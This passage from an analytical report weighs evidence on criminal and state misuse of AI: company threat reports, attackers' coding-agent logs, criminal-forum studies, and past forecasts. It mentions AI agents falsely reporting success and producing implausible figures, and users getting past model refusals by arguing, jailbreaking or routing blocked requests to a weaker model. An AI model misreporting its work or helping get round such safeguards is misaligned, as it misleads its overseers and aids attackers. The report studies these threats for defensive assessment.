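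Anthropic hosted the model, so it could observe the agent directly, which is much better evidence of AI use than inferring it from clever behaviour, as the MIT ransomware paper did. The evidence that the break-ins succeeded is weaker, because an agent can falsely report success. Guru and colleagues name no victims and give no figure for how many decisions people made, so outside specialists cannot verify the break-ins or the degree of autonomy from their account. The score of 100 does not help verify either claim, because Anthropic devised the scoring method and knew about the case before publishing the method.

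It is also unclear how much AI added. Security-testing software works without AI, and the intruders whom Hutchins and colleagues studied had no language models. Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is accurate, a competent human team might have achieved the same. The most likely gain is that fewer people could attack more targets. Measuring that would require knowing how many people took part and what a similar group managed without AI.

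### Speed, scale and depth

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The report covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's output). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found.

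That warning applies, for example, to Anthropic's statement that AI directly carried out or orchestrated a majority of the cyber operations in the report. The company picked those cases because they were unusual. The share could be far lower among all attackers who use Claude, and the 832 accounts suggest that most attackers were still asking for help with preparation.

Anthropic defines uplift as the harm AI caused beyond what would have happened without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. In one example of speed, an extortion gang went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, a criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, and the hacker with the stolen keys tracked 42 political and media organisations and got inside at least 14. On depth, the same hacker built a search engine for exposing members of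 a political movement, with tens of millions of stolen records.

These results are impressive for so few people, but none comes with a comparison. Three hours is quick, but Anthropic does not report how long a skilled criminal with the same token would have taken without AI. The company's claim that such campaigns would previously have required teams is an expert judgement. It may well be sound, since the company's investigators know the field, but they did not measure uplift as the trials with volunteers did.

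Anthropic also distinguishes how autonomous an attack is from how severe it is. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them even when agents ran unsupervised for hours or days. The attacks mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Autonomy made the attacks cheaper, and Anthropic expects this to make smaller victims worth attacking.

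In other areas of harm, some records show what people attempted but not how well it worked. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a weapons team in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. After one test apparently failed, the team came back to Claude within hours to find out why. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that could collect calls and messages from 25 million phones. The consultant had the backing of a state's security services, so the danger depended on official access to the phone network as well as on the software.

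### Influence operations and their audiences

Influence operations are the easiest kind of misuse to follow beyond the AI company's records, because the people running them want the public to see the results. Anthropic and OpenAI rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of reach from the Brookings Institution. Category 1 is material confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

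Anthropic's September report describes nine operations and gives ratings for eight of them. The descriptions below follow the company's attributions.

| Operation | Material or network | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about Kenyan politics | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Commercial platform for Malaysian elections | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
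| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts and broadcasts through its own media | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | 3 |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio programmes | 4 |

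Publishing in volume was evidently not enough to attract an audience. The French agency published in about 20 languages, yet most of its articles drew little visible response. The Russian operation reached people because it had a radio station. In the ninth case, staff and contractors for Russian state media used Claude as an editorial assistant and published through channels that already had audiences. These operations show how hard it is to get people to engage at all, a step the persuasion experiments skipped because their participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot.

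The ratings are less exact than they look. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes Category 3 as activity on multiple platforms with some signs that it had reached authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 after finding its videos on several platforms, but found no evidence that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. By OpenAI's description, the operation would be a 2. A one-category difference between the two companies' cases may therefore not reflect a real difference between the operations.

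The Russian campaign in OpenAI's August report promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. It used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copied from other people's work. Typical posts got few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3 and considered the fake institution more significant than the size of its audience.

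### OpenAI's first Category 5

OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two operations with wider reach. One was Russian and targeted Latin America. Its operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

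OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating measures the reach of the whole operation, most of which did not involve AI. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to produce some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of their success.

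AI probably mattered more to the second operation, which came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. That is one specialist's opinion, but writing fluent English is plausibly hard for such a group, and a language model can do it for them.

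The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The people and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference most likely came from the editors who gave the articles an audience. The size of that audience is uncertain. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may never have seen an article by the fake journalists.

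Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years: those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. Anthropic's cases show this pattern too. OpenAI had concluded in an early report that its services did not appear to have meaningfully increased such operations' audiences. The Iranian articles are a reason to qualify that conclusion, but they don't overturn it for the typical operation.

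Companies can also overestimate an operation's reach at first. In October 2024, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Africa and Britain Category 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI looked at the operation again the next year, one of its main accounts on X had 172 followers, and the company saw no evidence that the operation's videos had become popular elsewhere.

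Audience size is the wrong measure of harm for some operations. The exiled Iranian group in Anthropic's report had an AI agent imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and it compiled profiles of people inside Iran that probably included their arrest histories. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, but someone in Iran who confides in the fake activist may be in serious danger even if nobody else reads the conversation.

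### Misuse outside the records

A company can describe only the misuse it detects, so its records are much more likely to include users who were careless or whom somebody else was already watching. Linvill said that the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut for their paperwork helped get them caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a scam operation in Cambodia. Anthropic found the Kenyan posts after a tip from OpenAI, and the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

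OpenAI says its investigators now use AI agents to find suspicious patterns and handle more cases. If the company exposes more operations next year, the increase may reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. It says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the record would look the same if attackers had bypassed them undetected.

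Each company also sees only how its own models are used. Researchers on a state-backed project asked Claude for help with altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it would spread more easily or evade immunity. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the platform the researchers were using passed them to a rival model with weaker safeguards, according to Basu. Anthropic's records show that its safeguards worked, but the other company's model answered the requests that Claude had blocked. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no records with any company.

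Combining the companies' cases would not solve this, because people move between models. Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) identifies the actor behind it as one that OpenAI had banned the year before. A combined list would count that actor twice unless someone noticed the overlap. It would also miss anyone who used only models whose makers publish nothing.

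### The companies' interest in the story

A threat report is also publicity. It presents the company as vigilant and its models as powerful enough to worry about, which helps with governments and customers. But companies also have an interest in not disclosing that spies and extortionists used their products. A company can serve both interests by publishing dramatic cases in which it banned the users.

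Some of the misuse that AI companies report is aimed at the companies themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes campaigns, apparently from China, that criticised American data centres and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a strong reason to want the public to distrust their critics. It nevertheless reported no evidence that the data-centre campaign had meaningful reach beyond its own activity, and rated it Category 1.

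The SlashGear headline *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* contradicted that finding. The article says that the campaigns gained little traction and cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans said they would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. A reader who saw only the headline might dismiss that opposition as a product of foreign propaganda.

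Of the kinds of misuse Anthropic reports, distillation affects its own interests most directly. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's accusations against seven Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and, at their peak, drew nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Claude. Anthropic is the source of these figures and the injured party, and it competes with the laboratories it accuses. But it is well placed to count requests to its own model, so the volume is easier to believe than any claim about what the rivals gained from it.

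Outside confirmation is the best protection against a company's bias, and several cases in Anthropic's report have some. Outside investigators independently identified the people behind the Central African operation, and in July 2026 Microsoft described the method a Russian espionage group had used to reach hotel guests. Journalists had documented a surveillance vendor's product three years before Anthropic found someone building a similar system with Claude. The 832 banned accounts have no such confirmation because Anthropic anonymised them before publishing the results.

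## Evidence from intrusions, attackers' prompt logs and criminal forums

An AI company's records cover only the people who use its models. Investigators can also find traces of AI misuse in victims' networks, on attackers' computers and in what criminals write to one another. This evidence depends less on what a single company detects and chooses to publish. People who investigate break-ins describe rapid change, but researchers who read criminal forums find that AI has changed little about the technical side of computer crime.

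### A year of reports from Google

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on attackers' use of AI several times between November 2025 and November 2026. According to the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the evidence comes from the group's own research, from records of Google's AI model Gemini, and from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. The Gemini records have the same blind spots as Anthropic's records of Claude. Mandiant's investigators may see an intrusion regardless of which AI model the intruder used, if any.

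| Report | What Google presented as new | How Google put it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that uses a language model while it runs | "Still nascent" |
| February 2026 | Interest in building AI agents | Attackers are "beginning to show interest" |
| May 2026 | A criminal attack on an unknown software flaw | Google "believes" criminals developed it with AI |
| September 2026 | Agents as a working part of attacks | Attackers have "moved beyond simple" prompting |
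| November 2026 | A fully automated attack | A "significant threshold" |

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malicious programs that use a language model to generate new code during an attack, partly to avoid detection. Three months later, Google found that Xanthorox, a service advertised on the criminal market as an independent AI model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. In a shorter post, Google (2026) said it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced intruders, many of them state-backed) attack leading AI models directly, though private organisations had often tried to copy such models.

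Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

This evidence is valuable because Mandiant starts from break-ins rather than cases of AI use, so it also sees intrusions in which AI played no part. But its standard for attributing a breach to AI is strict. If a model writes an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, an investigator may reasonably blame human failure. An intruder can also use AI entirely outside the victim's network, where Mandiant may find no trace of it.

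In May 2026 Google was already describing the "industrial-scale application of generative models". Gizmodo quotes its September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", as reporting that attackers had gone beyond simple prompting in the previous quarter. In one case described by CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several linked agents and took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. Like the speeds in Anthropic's report, this figure is given without a comparison.

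The broadest claim comes from the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, who says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all of them use it "in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. This is probably a safe working assumption for defenders, but it is weak evidence because it covers both a spy who runs a team of AI agents and a thief who uses AI to correct the spelling in an email.

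The reports also cannot show how quickly AI use grew over the year, because they list new developments without counting how often attackers used AI. A much better measure would be the share of Mandiant's investigations that found signs of AI, counted by the same rules every quarter.

### An attack on an unknown flaw

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix is available when the attack begins. This one got past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, a criminal group had planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google discovered the flaw first, worked with the software's maker to fix it and disrupted the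 operation.

The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others. The flaw was real, since the vendor fixed it. Google "believes" that AI played a part in the exploit, but this is a judgement about how the criminals worked. Nobody knows how many victims the attack would have had, because Google stopped it.

It also matters whether the AI found the flaw or only wrote the program that exploits it. Having a model write the program saves time but leaves the hardest work to the person. If the model also found the flaw, people with much less skill could attempt such attacks. Evidence that a model wrote the program would not show that it found the flaw. It is easy to believe that a model could have found it, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws by April, but few people had access to that model.

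### How automated is "fully automated"?

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November describes an attack in which Russian-speaking hackers used an AI system that succeeded without human help, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google found that such tools work faster but less stealthily, leaving conspicuous traces.

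Which attack came first depends on the definition of "fully automated", and each organisation can claim a first by using a slightly different one. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, says that Google's analysts now put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. An attack at that stage is "fully automated" only if the human's part, such as choosing the targets, does not count against full automation. Anthropic had reported GTG-1002's agent-run campaign a year earlier, and the press had reported ransomware run by a language model in July.

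Hultquist told the press that the attacks do not rely on "groundbreaking methods" and mostly exploit problems that organisations have left unfixed, but faster and on a larger scale. In September, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about its own cases. Google has a commercial reason to stress speed, and its announcement promoted a defence product that uses AI to find and repair flaws. The finding that the attacks left noisy traces is easier to believe because it makes them look less frightening. It also fits the security company Irregular's tests, in which newer models became much better at attacking but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

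Noise is a serious weakness against a company whose security team watches its network around the clock. It matters much less against a small firm with nobody watching. Google's separate report *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also warns of intrusions at "machine speed", which may be over before anyone reads the alert.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep records of the user's requests and the agent's actions on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research team, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of such records. The team found them because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

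Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" and describes cases chosen to cover the range of what it found, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common any behaviour is. They record in unusual detail what happened when things went wrong.

| Operator | What AI did | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Person building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Wrote the tool for someone who barely understood it | Nearly 2,000 Android TVs apparently under the person's control |
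| Bulk emailer | Built and ran a mailing platform | Persistent faults, and Gmail began to limit the mail |
| French-speaking credential thief | Helped turn public research into an automated operation | Data from 54 systems, after a scan of 9,180 |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Ran more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, none of which worked |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | Access to recordings from live cameras, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
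| Operators of a platform called Hephaestus | Divided attacks among more than a dozen agents | A series of break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

The main finding is that how much AI helps attackers depends largely on their existing skill. According to Talos, unsophisticated users could produce malicious software that worked to some extent, but they could not improve or repair it. Skilled users built far more effective systems, and some searched for unknown flaws to disclose or sell.

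The cases also show that attackers can be better at running their operations than at programming. Talos judged the bulk emailer to be an intermediate-to-advanced email operator but a novice-to-intermediate programmer. The emailer knew how mail providers treat suspicious senders and had ideas for the platform's design, but left nearly all the engineering to the AI. Axios describes the French-speaking thief as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, though Talos adds that the thief was an intermediate operator of attacks. Calling either of them simply a novice would overstate what a beginner can do with AI.

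Talos inferred each person's skill mostly from the same logs that show how well they did. Someone whose project failed may look like a novice because it failed, which would make the link between skill and success seem stronger than it is. To avoid this, someone would have to judge each person's skill from earlier work, without seeing the results of the logged projects.

The logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of what it achieved. The bulk emailer's AI-built reports contained implausible figures, including one that showed 2,050 emails sent and exactly 2,050 delivered. The operator noticed, and much of the AI's later work went into repairing faults it had introduced. In another part of the project, the AI wrote marketing emails, but the logs do not confirm that anyone sent them, so counting every generated message as an attack could overstate the number of attacks.

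The sample also includes only people who left their files exposed, so careful attackers are probably missing, although the operators of Hephaestus show that capable ones make mistakes too. Some of the people in the collection may not be attackers. One set of files contained more than 40 findings prepared for a company that had invited people to test its systems, and Talos thought the researcher who prepared them was legitimate. The Portuguese-speaking tester seemed to do some genuine consultancy work, but also tried passwords on a server they knew did not belong to the target.

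### A hundred million forum posts

Criminal forums give a much broader view of ordinary offenders. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "ChatGPT", "prompt" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

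There were too many of these to read closely, so the researchers analysed 3,203. They drew 600 at random in two ways and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They had proposed two possible futures. In one, AI agents let one person do the work of a whole criminal gang. In the other, which they call "vibercrime", people use AI for coding and routine chores while the business of crime stays much the same. The forums looked more like the second, although AI had only a small effect on beginners.

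Beginners got little from AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. People who could program saved some time, mostly on ordinary tasks they would otherwise have looked up. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new flaw. Chatbots sold specially to criminals attracted a lot of excited discussion but very few reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Google found much the same with Xanthorox.

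AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising revenue, run social media accounts that look human, and keep up fake romantic or sexual conversations. Many of these schemes earned little from each website or victim, so they relied on automation long before ChatGPT. Some still brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and needed a person to edit the output or avoid detection by the platform.

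Wider use of AI did not always raise profits. Website owners complained that people now read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting their pages. Romance fraudsters thought that potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead. If many criminals adopt the same tool, they compete for the same victims, and each may earn less even as the total number of attempts rises.

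Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026. They found that from January forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, as the software industry did. But beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people who announced a finished project then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Members used agents mostly for routine administration and running bots. The researchers advise policymakers not to panic.

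### The argument from a missing market

Hughes and colleagues found hardly any trade in tools, guides and services around AI agents. They accept that some people may have found powerful uses for AI and kept quiet about them, but argue that useful criminal techniques normally give rise to such a trade.

The argument is reasonable for techniques that still work after they are sold. A criminal with a good phishing script can often use it and sell copies too. The argument is weaker for unknown software flaws, because each additional attacker who exploits one makes it more likely that someone will notice and repair it.

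The market may also be missing for a simpler reason, which is that people have little need of a criminal supplier when they can get a tool from its maker for a monthly fee. In the study, when forum members asked for AI bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use ordinary commercial agents. But there was a lively trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots, which suggests that criminals wanted these products even if few reported great results.

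The sample may also be skewed, because a language model chose 81% of the threads in the main sample and 548 of the 575 (95%) in the sample for 2026. The model was right about whether a thread was relevant roughly 80% of the time, but nearly always wrong about what kind of AI use the thread described. The researchers warn that its choices alone would have given a misleading picture, because it favoured long discussions of coding. This bias should have made technical successes easier to find, so it does not explain why there were so few, but it may have hidden changes in fraud or harassment during 2026.

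### AI on the forum Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues studied one darknet forum, Dread, to find out at which stage of a fraud people discuss AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written in nine communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned the communities to six stages: acquiring technical tools, obtaining stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identities, carrying out the fraud, and laundering the proceeds.

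The researchers searched for 32 terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", and found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, or 0.3% of the total. Of these, 682 (62%) came from the hacking community, which represents the first stage. Only eight came from the banking and laundering communities, which represent the two final stages.

The last two communities account for only eight of the 1,102 mentions of AI, but they are also small, with 17,698 of the 373,024 posts and comments. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the other communities did, there would have been about 55 mentions. Leaving out the hacking community, whose members talk about AI far more than anyone else, lowers the expected number to about 25. That threefold difference is smaller than the raw count suggests, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

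Sundriyal and colleagues also propose that delays between stages could give defenders early warning. AI was first mentioned in the bank community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community after 27 months. The bank delay is a weak basis for a forecast, because that community had only three mentions. If three mentions fell at random over the 35 months the researchers counted after the release, all three would come after the first 18 months about 11% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the laundering delay, unless most of that community's five mentions came from one or two conversations.

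The study measures discussion of AI, although it describes its subject as adoption. Someone who uses a chatbot to write to a bank has little reason to mention the chatbot when asking how to move the money. None of the nine communities is devoted to romance scams or spam, where Hughes and colleagues saw the clearest gains. The low count at the final stages is therefore weak evidence about AI use in those crimes.

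Anthropic's records of banned accounts also show AI use concentrated in the preparation for attacks. Agreement between two such different sources makes the pattern more credible, although both may miss the later stages of an attack.

### Beginners, experts and poor attackers

The forum studies and the company reports partly describe different people. Hughes and colleagues set out to study the open underground, not organised crime groups or states. GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored group, would probably not ask for advice on a public forum, so its absence there is not evidence against Anthropic's account of it.

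Companies also report lone criminals who achieved a great deal, so differences between the populations studied cannot fully explain the conflicting findings. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) does not necessarily contradict the finding that AI does little for beginners, because an attacker with few resources may still be skilled. An experienced intruder working alone, for example, could benefit enormously from a model that does the work of five assistants. The beginners on the forums often lacked the knowledge to judge the model's work.

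The Talos logs, which come from actual use, support this reading. They show people building on real knowledge to extend what they could do, as the bulk emailer did. This may also help explain why Anthropic found only a weak correlation between technical skill and its risk scores, since someone who knows a great deal about fraud or email can look technically unskilled and still be dangerous. However, the person with the Android TVs had little technical understanding and still got a basic tool, so beginners can gain something too.

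### Dates, talk and silence

The forum data could be too old. Most of Google's reports of autonomous attacks date from the second half of 2026, while the Dread data and the main Cambridge sample end around the start of the year. The extra Cambridge data weaken this explanation without ruling it out. They extend past both the exploit that Google reported in May and the quarter of the six-hour theft, and the researchers still saw no major disruption. But they stop four months before Google announced a fully automated attack, and new techniques may take longer than that to reach ordinary offenders.

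Forum posts can also overstate or understate what members do with AI. Members may exaggerate to sell something or impress others, and Hughes and colleagues point out that people are bad at judging their own productivity. Members may also stop mentioning AI once it is routine. In the hacking community on Dread, posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that members had come to regard AI as ordinary. Discussion could therefore fall while use rises. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this happened with AI-written articles, where discussion peaked early and then declined as the methods began to work.

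The hardest explanation to test is that skilled attackers use AI but never post about it, because the forums would look the same if no such attackers existed. Hephaestus and the exploit that Google stopped give it some support, since they show that capable attackers were using AI, or probably using it, in ways that forum members did not report. But such attackers still leave victims, and Mandiant's 2025 investigations did not find that AI directly caused most breaches. These attackers may have used AI heavily that year, but if so, it had not yet changed how most intrusions succeeded.

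The two reports disagree less once their claims are stated precisely. One good case is enough to support Google's report that certain kinds of attack have happened. Hughes and colleagues report that AI has not transformed ordinary computer crime, and a few remarkable cases would not contradict that. Neither finding gives the share of attacks in which AI made a difference. Matching recovered prompt logs to forum accounts would help, because it would show whether people who succeed in using AI talk about it.

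### Two opposite verdicts on safeguards

Talos and the Cambridge researchers disagree more directly about safeguards. Talos found that safeguards provided little protection, since most attackers persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques. The Cambridge researchers, Hughes and colleagues, found "compelling evidence" that safeguards were useful. From late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and often lasted only days.

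The two studies looked at different requests. Many forum members wanted a chatbot that would discuss any illegal topic, and a company can try to block such discussion in general. The people in the Talos logs mostly asked for programming and security work that legitimate professionals also need, so there was less reason for a model to refuse. The logs also over-represent persistent users, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no malicious project for Talos to find.

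Hughes and colleagues suggest using the prices criminals charge to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, one forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each, which implies that customers could not easily make the pictures themselves. Better safeguards should raise such prices. Price changes would need careful interpretation, though, because a new downloadable model could lower prices even as commercial models became harder to misuse.

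Safeguards that fail to prevent an attack can still make it take more work. In the Android TV case, the model supplied the basic tool before producing any objections, but the operator then had to argue against them repeatedly to get the tool repaired.

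## Past warnings compared with later events

Enough time has passed to compare some older warnings with later events. These comparisons can help in judging whether a new demonstration will lead to real attacks, which evidence about current attackers cannot show.

### The scenarios of 2018

Brundage and colleagues published their scenarios in February 2018, with a five-year horizon. Two scenarios match later events fairly closely. In one, chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat, and by March 2024 the press had reported the $25 million video-call fraud. In another, someone fabricates recordings of state leaders, and in January 2024 New Hampshire voters received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. Both cases occurred about six years after the scenarios were published and a year after the horizon, although earlier cases may exist.

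A third scenario was more accurate about how AI would be used than about the damage that would follow. In it, security specialists use AI to find software flaws, which makes well-defended systems safer. After a year or two, criminals in eastern Europe adopt the same methods and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices, most of them old or unpatched. The emergency countermeasures then break millions more. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and Google came to believe that criminals had used AI to develop an attack exploiting another such flaw. But nobody has reported an epidemic like WannaLaugh.

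The physical scenarios match later events least. Nearly nine years on, no publicly known attack resembles the one in which a robot kills a finance minister. Armed groups do attack with small drones, but Brundage and colleagues noted that Islamic State was already doing so by 2018, and they attributed this to cheap hobby drones rather than AI.

They also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. No one can say whether the majority was right, because an attack may leave no sign of AI use.

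Brundage and colleagues wrote that some of the scenarios were already happening in a limited form, so a later match may show only that a trend continued. Counting every match as a successful prediction could therefore overstate the list's accuracy.

### From demonstration to real use

Autonomous intrusion developed faster. In April 2024 Fang and colleagues reported that a GPT-4 agent could exploit known software flaws, and sceptics called the danger overhyped. Nineteen months later Anthropic reported the espionage campaign by GTG-1002. The sceptics had good reasons to doubt that the study showed a threat in 2024, but their criticism would have been wrong as a forecast.

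The study only loosely anticipated the campaign, though. Its agent attacked isolated programs one at a time, while the espionage group used a much newer model to attack real networks. The 2024 result was useful mainly as an early data point on models' rising ability.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. The winner did poorly against human experts, but the organisers expected rapid improvement. Measured from that contest, the delay before autonomous intrusion was nine years.

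| Warning or demonstration | Date | Later real case | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that tailors phishing messages to Twitter users | 2016 | Phishing emails written with WormGPT, in press reports from 2023 or early 2024 | About 7 years |
| Scenario of an impostor in a video chat | February 2018 | $25 million video-call fraud | About 6 years |
| Scenario of a robot that kills a minister | February 2018 | None known | Nearly 9 years so far |
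| Software that designs toxic molecules | 2021 | None known | About 5 years so far |
| Agent that exploits known flaws | April 2024 | Espionage campaign reported in November 2025 | 19 months |
| Ransomware whose code a model writes during the attack | August 2025 | Ransomware run by a language model, reported in July 2026 | 11 months |

The delays between demonstration and criminal use seem to be getting shorter, partly because long delays for recent demonstrations could not have been observed yet. By December 2026, the longest possible delay for a demonstration from August 2025 was 16 months. If another demonstration from that summer takes six years to reach criminals, it will not appear among the successes until 2031. Models have also improved a great deal, so the seven-year delay for phishing was partly a wait for better technology.

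### Election deepfakes in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying both. The warning seemed to come true within weeks, when calls faking President Biden's voice went out. According to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

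Nothing comparable followed. False stories did spread widely before the presidential election, but mostly as text, real images taken out of context, and conventionally edited video. A Russian network used actors to stage scenes, including one in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. That figure leaves out any fakes the checkers missed, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low number. But VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, also found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

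*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most useful study for estimating marginal risk. Its researchers examined every case of AI use that a WIRED project had collected from elections around the world, and estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. According to Schneier's summary in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Journalists picked the cases, so the proportion may be different for political deepfakes in general. The researchers deserve some credit as forecasters because they had predicted earlier that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse.

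Some specialists think the warnings themselves prevented the harm. Regulators banned AI voices in automated calls within days of the Biden recording, 16 states passed laws, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. These measures probably stopped some fakes, but they do not explain why people who wanted to mislead voters managed so well without AI. That success suggests that a shortage of convincing fakes was not what limited them.

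### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a second test, with better technology and different safeguards. In a March poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In October, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning and noted that people had expected 2024 to be the "first AI election".

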